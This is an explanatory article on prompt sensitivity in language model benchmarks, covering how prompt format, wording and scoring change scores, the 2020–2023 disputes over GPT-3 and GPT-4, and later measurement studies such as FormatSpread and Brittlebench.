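# Prompt sensitivity in language models: brittleness or hidden capacity?

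## What is prompt sensitivity, and what are the two readings of it?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's answers, or in its test score, when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The prompt is all the text given to the model, including instructions, examples, formatting and the question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines the term as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its prompt.

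Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports smaller losses in much newer systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some researchers conclude from such swings that the model's competence is shallow, others that the model can do more than the test showed. Both conclusions depend on details of how people test language models.

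### The parts of a prompt

A typical test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The evaluator does not feed the bare question to the model but slots it into a template. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, define an instruction template as a string with placeholders where the individual questions go. Sclar and colleagues divide the formatting further, into descriptors (the word "Question"), separators (the colon after it) and the spacing that joins one field to the next. Here is an invented question in what can be called the letter format:

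```
Choose the correct option and answer with its letter.
Question: Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

And here it is in a number format:

```
Choose the correct option and answer with its number.
QUESTION - Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? ||
(1) Venus || (2) Mercury || (3) Mars || (4) Earth || ANSWER -
```

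Both texts end where the answer should go, and the model continues from there. They differ in capitals, separators, line breaks and option labels, and in one word of the instruction, which is changed to fit the labels. The question, the options, their order and the correct answer are the same. Anyone who can answer one version has all the information needed to answer the other, so this is a meaning-preserving change.

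Rewording a prompt is more likely than reformatting it to change the task. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write thousands of paraphrases of task instructions, which a person then checked. About 10% of the paraphrases for one benchmark failed the check, and about 16% for another. An evaluator who skips this check may measure how a model responds to a different task. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) makes a related distinction between prompt sensitivity and "specification fragility", where a model fails because the prompt left part of the task vague or unstated. If the instruction above had been only "Choose", a model that wrote "Mercury" instead of "B" would not have made a mistake.

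The prompts above are zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions, in the same format, before the one the model has to answer. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain that these examples are added because a base model, which has been trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, may be unable to infer the intended task from a short prompt. Solved examples add information about the task, which could explain a higher score, whereas swapping a colon for a dash adds no such information.

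Evaluators also choose whether to show the model the answer options. In a cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each full answer as a continuation. In a multiple-choice format, the prompt lists labeled options, and the model has to produce a label. Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid that lists the options without labels and scores the full answer text. The choice of format hardly affects the meaning of the planet question, since Mercury is the right answer with or without a list. But if a question begins "Which of the following", leaving out the list removes information the model needs to answer it.

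### How an output becomes a score

One common way of scoring never asks the model to write anything. The evaluator reads off the probability the model gives to each option and counts the highest as its answer. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so for an option several tokens long the evaluator adds up logarithms:

score of an option = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

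Each additional token lowers the sum, which favours short options, so many evaluators divide it by the number of characters. Comparing only the labels avoids this problem but also changes the task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that predicting a letter is far simpler than predicting a complete answer of several tokens.

Suppose that in the letter format a model gives A (Venus) a probability of 0.30 and B (Mercury) 0.28, so its answer is marked wrong. In the number format it gives Venus 0.20 and Mercury 0.35, so its answer is marked right. Mercury's probability rose by only 0.07, but the score for the question went from 0 to 1. Qian and colleagues note that a steady rise in the probability of the correct answer doesn't improve accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, until that answer overtakes the others.

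The other common way is to let the model write an answer and then mark the text. A program can mark short answers. Sclar and colleagues, who used both methods, checked whether the output began with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Longer answers are harder to mark because people can express the same idea in many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models themselves. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who work at a British government body that tests advanced models, now the AI Security Institute, use a language model as the grader despite this circularity. It grades answers of 100 to 400 words against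 written guidance, and they compare its grades with those of human experts.

Evaluators cannot always choose between the two methods. Biderman and colleagues point out that many companies let outsiders see a model's text but not its probabilities, so outside evaluators can only grade the generated text.

A model's generated answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token at every step, so each prompt yields one fixed answer. If the model instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, the same prompt may yield "Mercury" on one run and "Venus" on the next, which is called sampling randomness. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically generate five answers to each question and average the grades. If a model gets three of five right under each of two prompts, its answers vary but its score shows no prompt sensitivity.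 If the average changes between prompts by more than it would across repeated runs of one prompt, the prompt is responsible.

### Performance and capability

Everything so far concerns performance, which is a model's score under one prompt and scoring rule. Capability is what the model is able to do. Researchers infer it from performance rather than observing it directly, and they disagree on its definition.

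The distinction between performance and competence comes from the study of human language and thought. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the case of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question, and lists prompt format among the things that can affect a language model's performance in a similar way.

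Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, so when they fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper suggests that, if the distinction applies at all, a model's competence corresponds to the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance to what it does when prompted.

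How much a high score under one format shows about capability depends on what "under ideal conditions" means. The score is strong evidence if those conditions include the best prompt anyone can find, but much weaker evidence if a capable model must cope with any reasonable prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it states how the testers prompted and equipped the model.

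### One model, two scores

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions like the one about the planets, scoring 40% with the letter format and 80% with the number format. The questions and the model are the same both times, and the model uses greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference. Picking options at random would score about 25%. Qian and colleagues describe a standard rescaling, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which puts chance at 0 and a perfect result at 1. It turns 40% into 0.20 and 80% into 0.73, so the rescaled score for the number format is more than three and a half times that for the letter format.

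According to the brittleness reading, the 80% score overstates what the model can do. This reading assumes that the two formats pose the same task. A system that had mastered the task would score about the same under both, and this one does not, so something other than mastery must be producing many of its correct answers. The usual explanation is that surface features of the prompt match patterns in the training text. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) draws this conclusion outright, after three models that had scored 100% on questions about time limits lost between 25 and 62.5 points under a restructured prompt. The paper argues that real competence should not vary with formatting that preserves meaning, so the perfect scores reflected "brittle pattern matching". *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) is more guarded. It cites sensitivity to formatting, alongside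 several other failures, as evidence that apparent reasoning may be the retrieval of responses seen in training. Someone who reads the invented case this way expects a third format to produce another unpredictable score, and would not rely on the model for work where the wording varies.

The hidden-capacity reading treats the 40% score as the misleading one. The number format contains no answers or hints, yet with it the model picks the right option 160 times out of 200, far more often than chance would predict. The model did not change between formats, so whatever produced those answers must already have been in it when it scored 40%, and the letter format got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure on a test always shows a lack of the competence being tested, when some side demand of the test may have caused the failure.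 On this reading, 80% is a lower bound on the model's ability, and a better prompt might reveal more.

That inference holds only if the better prompt doesn't contain the answers. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen remark that anyone can reach 100% by putting the correct answer into the prompt, but that this doesn't show how the model would handle new questions. Changing letters to numbers clearly doesn't supply any answers, but a long prompt full of worked solutions might.

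The score may also have changed because the scoring failed, in which case neither reading is needed. Suppose the model generates text, and under the letter format it often writes "Mercury" where the marking program accepts only "B". It may have chosen the right planet 160 times under both formats but received credit for only 80 of them under the letter format. The program can also give credit wrongly, as when it takes the first capital A in "A year on Venus is short" for a choice of option A, and option A happens to be correct. A score change that comes from extracting or marking the answers, rather than from the answers themselves, is a scoring artefact. Anyone arguing about the model's ability has to rule this out first.

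### Who fears what

The brittleness reading tends to attract researchers who are sceptical of claims about machine reasoning and worry that people will trust models too much. A company might see the 80% score, build the model into a product, and then find that it scores 40% with the way its customers phrase things. The study of time limits describes its drops in accuracy as a deployment risk for this reason.

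Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks, tend towards the hidden-capacity reading because they worry about underestimating a model. If the 200 questions concerned breaking into computer networks, a tester who tried only the letter format might report a weak model, and an attacker might later discover that it does better with the number format. Evaluators therefore practise elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or light further training. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, testing without elicitation may seriously underestimate both what models can achieve and what malicious users could do with them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that current tests cannot rule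 out a given harmful capability.

The division is rough. Millière and Rathkopf defend a version of the hidden-capacity reading on grounds of fair comparison between humans and machines, not danger. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen are interested in a model's best performance, but they guard against overestimating it by choosing their prompts on one set of questions and measuring final performance on a held-out set. The right measure also depends on the purpose of the test. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that people developing a language model look at how stable its performance is across many phrasings, while those building a single application on top of one can compare models by their best prompt. A hospital and a weapons inspector could agree on every fact about the model, including the 40% and 80% scores, and still need different numbers for their purposes.

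## How did the dispute begin, and who took which side?

The dispute began in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Earlier models usually had to be trained further for each new task, but users could give GPT-3 a task just by describing it in the prompt or including a few examples. People with no technical training could test it, and they soon noticed how much its output depended on the wording of the prompt. In July 2020, the blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* took one side, arguing that if GPT-3 fails at a task, that proves only that the prompt didn't work, not that the model can't do the task.

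### Grape juice

A month later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, took the opposite view in *MIT Technology Review*. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) included six passages that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In GPT-3's continuations of two others, a host whose table is too wide for the doorway saws the door in half, and a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned which words go together but nothing about the world.

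Marcus and Davis also printed a prompt that corrected GPT-3's grape-juice answer. It began with a note that some of the actions in the following questions had serious consequences and others were fine. It then repeated the story and gave two possible answers, that the mixture was dangerous or that it was safe. GPT-3 chose the safe one. Marcus and Davis rejected the inference they expected an optimist to draw, that the model had the knowledge all along and was merely confused by the language. Their reason was that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

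These two outputs are weaker evidence than either side needs. The first prompt did not include a question about whether the drink was safe. It reads like the opening of a story, and a story that dwells on a stray ingredient and a blocked nose may well end in a poisoning, even if its writer knows that grape juice is harmless. The second prompt did include the question, but random guessing would also have produced "safe" half the time. The two prompts set different tasks, so the change between them did not preserve meaning. A similar problem arises with a passage about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, which ended "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." That is useless as an answer but unremarkable as the next line of a monologue. The sawn door is harder to excuse, since removing the top half of a door does nothing for a table that is too wide.

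The six passages came from a larger set. OpenAI had not given the critics access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. Marcus and Davis report 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, with most prompts run twice, once with greedy decoding and once with some randomness. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) later counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses on these questions, which were meant to trip GPT-3 up.

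Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had used early access to GPT-3 to write poems and parodies, became the best-known advocate of the other side. His maxim was that sampling a model's output "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He argued that testers should ask whether any prompt works, not whether a particular one does. He compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a frightened or hostile child and trusts the score. He said critics should have tried several prompts, checked their sampling settings and looked at where the answers went wrong before claiming that a model couldn't do something. He also complained that Marcus and Davis had searched for failures using AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a modified GPT-3. When Summers-Stay gave the problems that had failed there to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

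Branwen could cite prompt changes that fixed bigger failures than the grape juice one. One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 had done no better than chance with OpenAI's own prompt, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Its arithmetic also improved greatly when the numbers were written with commas. But Branwen reported one failure he could not fix. He gave GPT-3 strings of digits and tested whether it could learn parity (whether a count is odd or even). However many solved examples he added, the model gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probabilities. By his own maxim, even this did not prove that GPT-3 was incapable of the task, and it is hard to say what result would.

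### A model without a fixed set of skills

Both sides wrote as if GPT-3 either had a given piece of knowledge or lacked it. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost for short, came to doubt this after reading tens of thousands of model outputs. In the unfinished draft *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) reported seeing a long series of imitations of different kinds of people, which succeeded or failed almost independently of one another. Nost saw "no single, stable trove of skills" that a model draws on as needed.

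The draft compares a language model to a student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test. We normally assume that the student has learned half the material. But the student might know how to solve every problem and still get some wrong when they say "solve for X" instead of "find X". Or the student might be playing the part of someone weak at mathematics and, after one slip, keep making the same mistake to stay in character. Nost thought that language models make both of these kinds of error all the time, so a score of 50% means something different for a model than for a person.

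Nost's position draws on both readings. Nost believed that prompting vastly underestimates what a model knows in principle, because developers train it to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, rather than to show what it can do. But Nost also found it hard to say that any language model definitely had a given capability, because every skill that appeared in one output was missing from another.

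In a reply under the draft, the commenter janus, a self-described enthusiast for large models, reported asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% when the prompt contained ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt had no solved examples but imitated the documentation of the programming language Python. Putting five different numbers in random order would succeed less than 1% of the time, so even the lowest score was not luck. The best prompt gave no more information about how to sort than the others did.

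Janus took the result to show that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always access what it had learned. A sceptic could answer that a system that fails to sort five numbers 72% of the time when asked in plain English can't sort in the sense that matters to its users. Janus partly agreed, writing that GPT-3 does not behave as if it had a central repertoire of skills that determines how well it does from one prompt to the next. Janus did not know whether the weaker prompts triggered a different and worse method of sorting or a corrupted version of the same one.

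### Old prompts, new model

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the debate ran in a cycle: a critic, usually Marcus, shows that a model fails at something trivial, a bigger model then does it easily, and the critics find something slightly less trivial. He took six of the critics' prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and ran them on OpenAI's newer version of the model, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly.

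Davis and Marcus objected that retesting only the old failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran 80 of their examples and counted 40 successes, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The new version went off topic less and made subtler errors, but some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. The grape-juice story now ended with the remark that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. Davis and Marcus marked this as flawed, though they considered the answer Alexander had received to the same prompt clearly correct.

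In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus grants that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but maintains that the underlying problem remained. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he asked what follows from the fact that he and Davis could keep finding failures in models that kept improving. However, none of these reruns could settle the original argument, because they put the same prompts to newer models. A right answer in 2022 doesn't show whether the GPT-3 of 2020 knew that grape juice was harmless.

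### "Yo be real"

GPT-3 had trouble with nonsense questions from the start. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) reported that when asked how many eyes the sun has, the model answered one. In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used similar questions in *The Economist* to argue that there was nothing behind GPT-3's fluency. The LessWrong user rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* that nobody had told the model it was allowed to object. His prompt told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer properly if a question concerned something that had happened. He claimed that with this prompt GPT-3 could often tell nonsense questions from real ones.

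One commenter under the post pointed out how much the announcement itself might contribute. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader with no warning might give a new question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. After the announcement that chance might be 1 in 3. How much evidence the reader then needs follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

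Being 80% sure that a question is nonsense means having odds of 4 to 1. Someone who starts at 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 8. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that multiplies them by about 40,000, which is 5,000 times as strong. A simple clue, such as two words from unrelated subjects in one sentence, could be enough in the first case but useless in the second. The commenter's starting figures are guesses, but with any similar figures, the prompt made the task easier as well as clearer.

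Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was using a clue of this sort. He predicted that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, not meaningful questions from meaningless ones, and would therefore reply "yo be real" to unusual questions that made perfect sense. He also thought the prompt was flawed because people might say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. He changed the instructions to allow three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He added one example for each reply, asking in turn who wrote the Gettysburg Address, what Lincoln's barber was named, and how many pieces of sound there are in a cloud.

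His prediction came true for three questions. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also responded "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave a real answer to only seven questions, getting five right and two wrong. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but wrongly gave the same answer for 7 April.

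Davis reported every question he had tried with this prompt. He concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable". His changes to the prompt might have caused the rejections, but he had also run some of the questions with rictic's exact wording, and GPT-3 still rejected the ones it had rejected before. Where it had said "I don't know", it now gave wrong answers.

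Commenters under rictic's post reran the test with mixed results. One found that GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. A second suspected that the sampling settings were responsible, and had the model generate 20 answers to each question and keep the most probable. GPT-3 then replied sensibly that no record existed for several obscure facts, but it treated as nonsense the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly for the first commenter. When the first commenter added "don't know" as an option, GPT-3 gave that reply to the Harding question in one run and "yo be real" in another. The settings included some randomness, so the wording may not explain the difference.

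Fixing the prompt resolved one complaint, but the model could fail the next few questions and revive it. Testers generally chose those questions after seeing the prompt, often because they expected the model to fail. Davis described another batch of his GPT-3 tests from that year, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". This particular dispute lapsed when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, because commenters reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions without a special prompt.

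### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

The next dispute was over whether GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, had lost abilities. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the model's March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Two of the tests attracted most of the attention.

One test asked GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was nearly always right and the June version nearly always wrong. Because every number in the original test was prime, the test could not distinguish a loss of mathematical skill from a change in the model's habit of answering yes or no. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, though neither had checked anything. If half the numbers had been composite, both would have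 scored 50%. GPT-4 had gone from mostly answering yes to mostly answering no.

In the other test, GPT-4 wrote short programs, and the score was the number that ran exactly as written. Far fewer did in June. The newer version had started to put three backquote marks before and after its code, a common way to format code for display on a web page. Running those marks as part of the program causes an error even if the code between them is good, so the drop was largely an artefact of the scoring. The test also did not check whether the programs that ran gave the right results, so it could not show that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer.

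Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, are known for attacking exaggerated claims about AI, but they were among those who disputed the popular conclusion that GPT-4 was deteriorating. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability. They said that GPT-4's behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, and that users now needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability.

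That is the language of the hidden-capacity reading, which fits the code test well because someone who deletes the backquote marks can run the program inside. It fits the prime-number test less well, because the evidence gives no reason to think that GPT-4 had the skill in March, and so no reason to think that it lost the skill by June or that a better prompt could recover it. An intact capability also doesn't help a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically and stopped working over the summer.

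Narayanan and Kapoor were just as suspicious of results that flattered the model. In the same talk they asked whether GPT-4 had passed professional examinations in law and medicine or had simply memorised the answers. They could not be sure, but on one coding benchmark GPT-4 solved every problem published before 5 September 2021 and none published later. They also criticised a study that found a liberal bias in ChatGPT, partly because it used multiple-choice questions and a further trick to force the model to give an opinion. In each case they asked whether the test had measured a property of the model or a product of the prompt.

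## How far do scores move when only the prompt changes?

The disputes over GPT-3 and GPT-4 involved only a few prompts at a time, often chosen by people who had a result in mind. Researchers have since measured prompt sensitivity more systematically, by keeping the model and the questions fixed and recording the score under many versions of the prompt. They often report the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. Testing more versions can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over 10 versions is not directly comparable with one over 30.

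### Order, format and wording

Early work, including a 2022 study by Yao Lu and colleagues, examined the order of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* that reordering the same examples can cause large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model is often not the best for another. They also cite later work in which the effect became much weaker once the prompt held hundreds of examples.

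The 76-point difference that Sclar and colleagues found came from formatting alone. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates new formats from an existing one. The rules can change separators, spacing, capital letters and the style of option labels, but never the words of a field name. They use only values that are common in prompts, and they forbid unnatural combinations. The solved examples and their order stay the same.

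Such a grammar generates more formats than anyone can afford to test in full. Their search program, FormatSpread, therefore treats formats like slot machines with unknown payouts. The user sets a budget, counted in single answers from the model, and the program spends the first half of it looking for the best format. For each format it keeps a probability distribution over the true accuracy:

accuracy of a format ~ Beta(α + number right so far, β + number wrong so far)

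α and β express the starting guess. In each round, the program draws one random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's counts. A format with 2 right answers out of 20 will rarely produce the highest draw, so the program soon stops testing it. The program uses the second half of its allotted evaluations to find the worst format in the same way, starting from the results already collected.

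Sclar and colleagues ran this search on 53 tasks, with 10 random formats for each. The 76-point spread came from LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta. The median spread across models, tasks and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. In a separate run with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The typical spread is therefore about a tenth of the 76-point one, but it is still large enough to change comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

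Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of the instruction. After checking the paraphrases by hand, they had about 240 valid ones per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. The study covered 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, although they tested OpenAI's models only in a small side experiment. They compared rankings using Kendall's W, which equals 1 when every paraphrase puts the models in the same order and approaches 0 when the orders are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. Rankings may have been steadier on the harder tasks partly because all of their prompts included an example of the expected answer format, and partly because the five smallest models were not tested on them.

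One model, T0pp, ranked first on a reasoning task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% and raised that of a larger version by 46%. Some of this variation is noise, because each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, and a score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. But noise can't account for all of it, because the differences between the models' rankings or scores across paraphrases were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks.

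Bowen Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the phrasings that produce a model's lowest scores. The chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 9.38% with its worst prompts, about 45 points below its best, according to their figures as quoted by Sadrieh (2026) in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. This model had a better average score than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher, at 0.156 against 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues regard the worst score as a lower bound on a model's capability, and as more informative than an average.

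### One character between the examples

All of these models are now old, but Su and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones with a much smaller change. They kept the questions and solved examples the same and varied only the character that separated the examples, trying 30 options that included the comma, the hash sign and the line break.

On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the spread was 18 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of these models in first place by choosing the separator. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce the spread. Llama-3.1-70B had a smaller spread than the 8B version on MMLU (16 points against 18) but a larger one on a test of common sense (40 against 29).

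The biggest MMLU spread belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with a question mark. But its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and those figures show that the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance on its own:

(69.3 − 33.0)² / (30 × 8.8²) ≈ 0.57

GPT-4o did fairly well with most separators but collapsed with the question mark, so a test using only that separator would have made it look like a poor model. Llama-3.1-8B shows nearly the opposite pattern. It averaged 39.8% and reached 52.0% only with the line break, an ordinary separator. Anyone who tested it only with line breaks would have seen it at its best. The spread can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

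Su and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-8B find an entry in a list and return the value beside it, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, was 25% stronger on the correct entry when the separator was a line break instead of a space. The model was therefore worse at picking out the relevant part of the prompt when the separator was a poor one.

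The researchers next told the model in the prompt which character separated the examples. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's average on the common-sense test from 52.2% to 77.8%, but the gain on a set of school science questions was only 1.5 points. Without that information, the model has to work out where one example ends and the next begins. This is easy with a line break and harder with a question mark, since questions contain question marks too. Some of the lost points may therefore come from an unclear prompt. Unclear prompts and faulty scoring may also affect the results in much of this literature.

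### Brittlebench

The broadest test of newer models is *Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta updated in October 2026. They took existing benchmarks and made four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing function words such as "of" and "to", stray spaces, and words run together or split apart.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the text.
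- Augmentation adds text that the question doesn't need, such as a persona for the model, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question, using GPT-4o to write the new version.

To check whether the four riskiest word-level changes preserved meaning, the researchers had a language model judge 2,400 altered questions. The model flagged only five as having lost something crucial, in some cases because a split had broken up a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts also checked a smaller sample and agreed with the model in 94% of cases. Since the model passed almost every question, most of the remaining 6% were probably ones the experts considered damaged, so the true failure rate could be a few per cent, well above the model's 0.2%.

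The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in each group. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Accuracy with original prompt (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
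| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

In the word-level column, every model loses between 6.5 and 9.4 points when someone garbles the words, even though the strongest and weakest models differ by 35 points or more in accuracy. Losses in the padding column vary more, from below 2 points for the two commercial models to above 20 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper concludes that frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones, which is true for garbled words but not for padding.

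Damaged questions could explain part of the word-level losses. If 6% of questions became unanswerable and the model had to guess at them, a model with 79% accuracy would lose about 3 points. That is most of the 4.3 points Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos, but only a third of the 9.3 points GPT-5 lost. The test also used far more typos than most people would make. By default, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling.

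GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, but the researchers kept this to a minimum, so the table may not reflect how it behaves at full effort. Its results also varied a great deal between benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for its paraphrasing loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

Tasks that require a written answer produced larger losses. On a set of short programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model had copied the broken words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the program could not run even where its logic was sound. On school-level arithmetic problems, padding cut the same model's score from 65% to 20%, but the researchers found no similarly obvious fault in the output. Llama 3.3 70B's score on the arithmetic problems rose from 54% to 66% with padding.

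A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. The researchers also report rank correlations, where 1 means the order stayed the same and one swap between neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so it rarely did more than swap one or two pairs of neighbours. Adding line breaks at the beginning and end changed the order much more, with a correlation of 0.63.

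Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step before answering reduced the accuracy lost to typos, missing function words and extra spaces by only 0.4 points. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without the reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. (These scores are higher than those in the table partly because they leave out questions where a program failed to extract an answer.) The changes to the prompt also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another language model, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

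### Splitting the variance

An average loss doesn't show whether a model keeps failing the same questions or gets different ones wrong each time. To separate the two, *Brittlebench* gives every answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and splits the variance of these numbers into two parts:

total variance = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance, across questions, of each question's average score over all the prompts. V_prompt is the variance of a question's scores across prompts, averaged over all the questions. A question that the model gets right under a share *p* of the prompts contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to that average.

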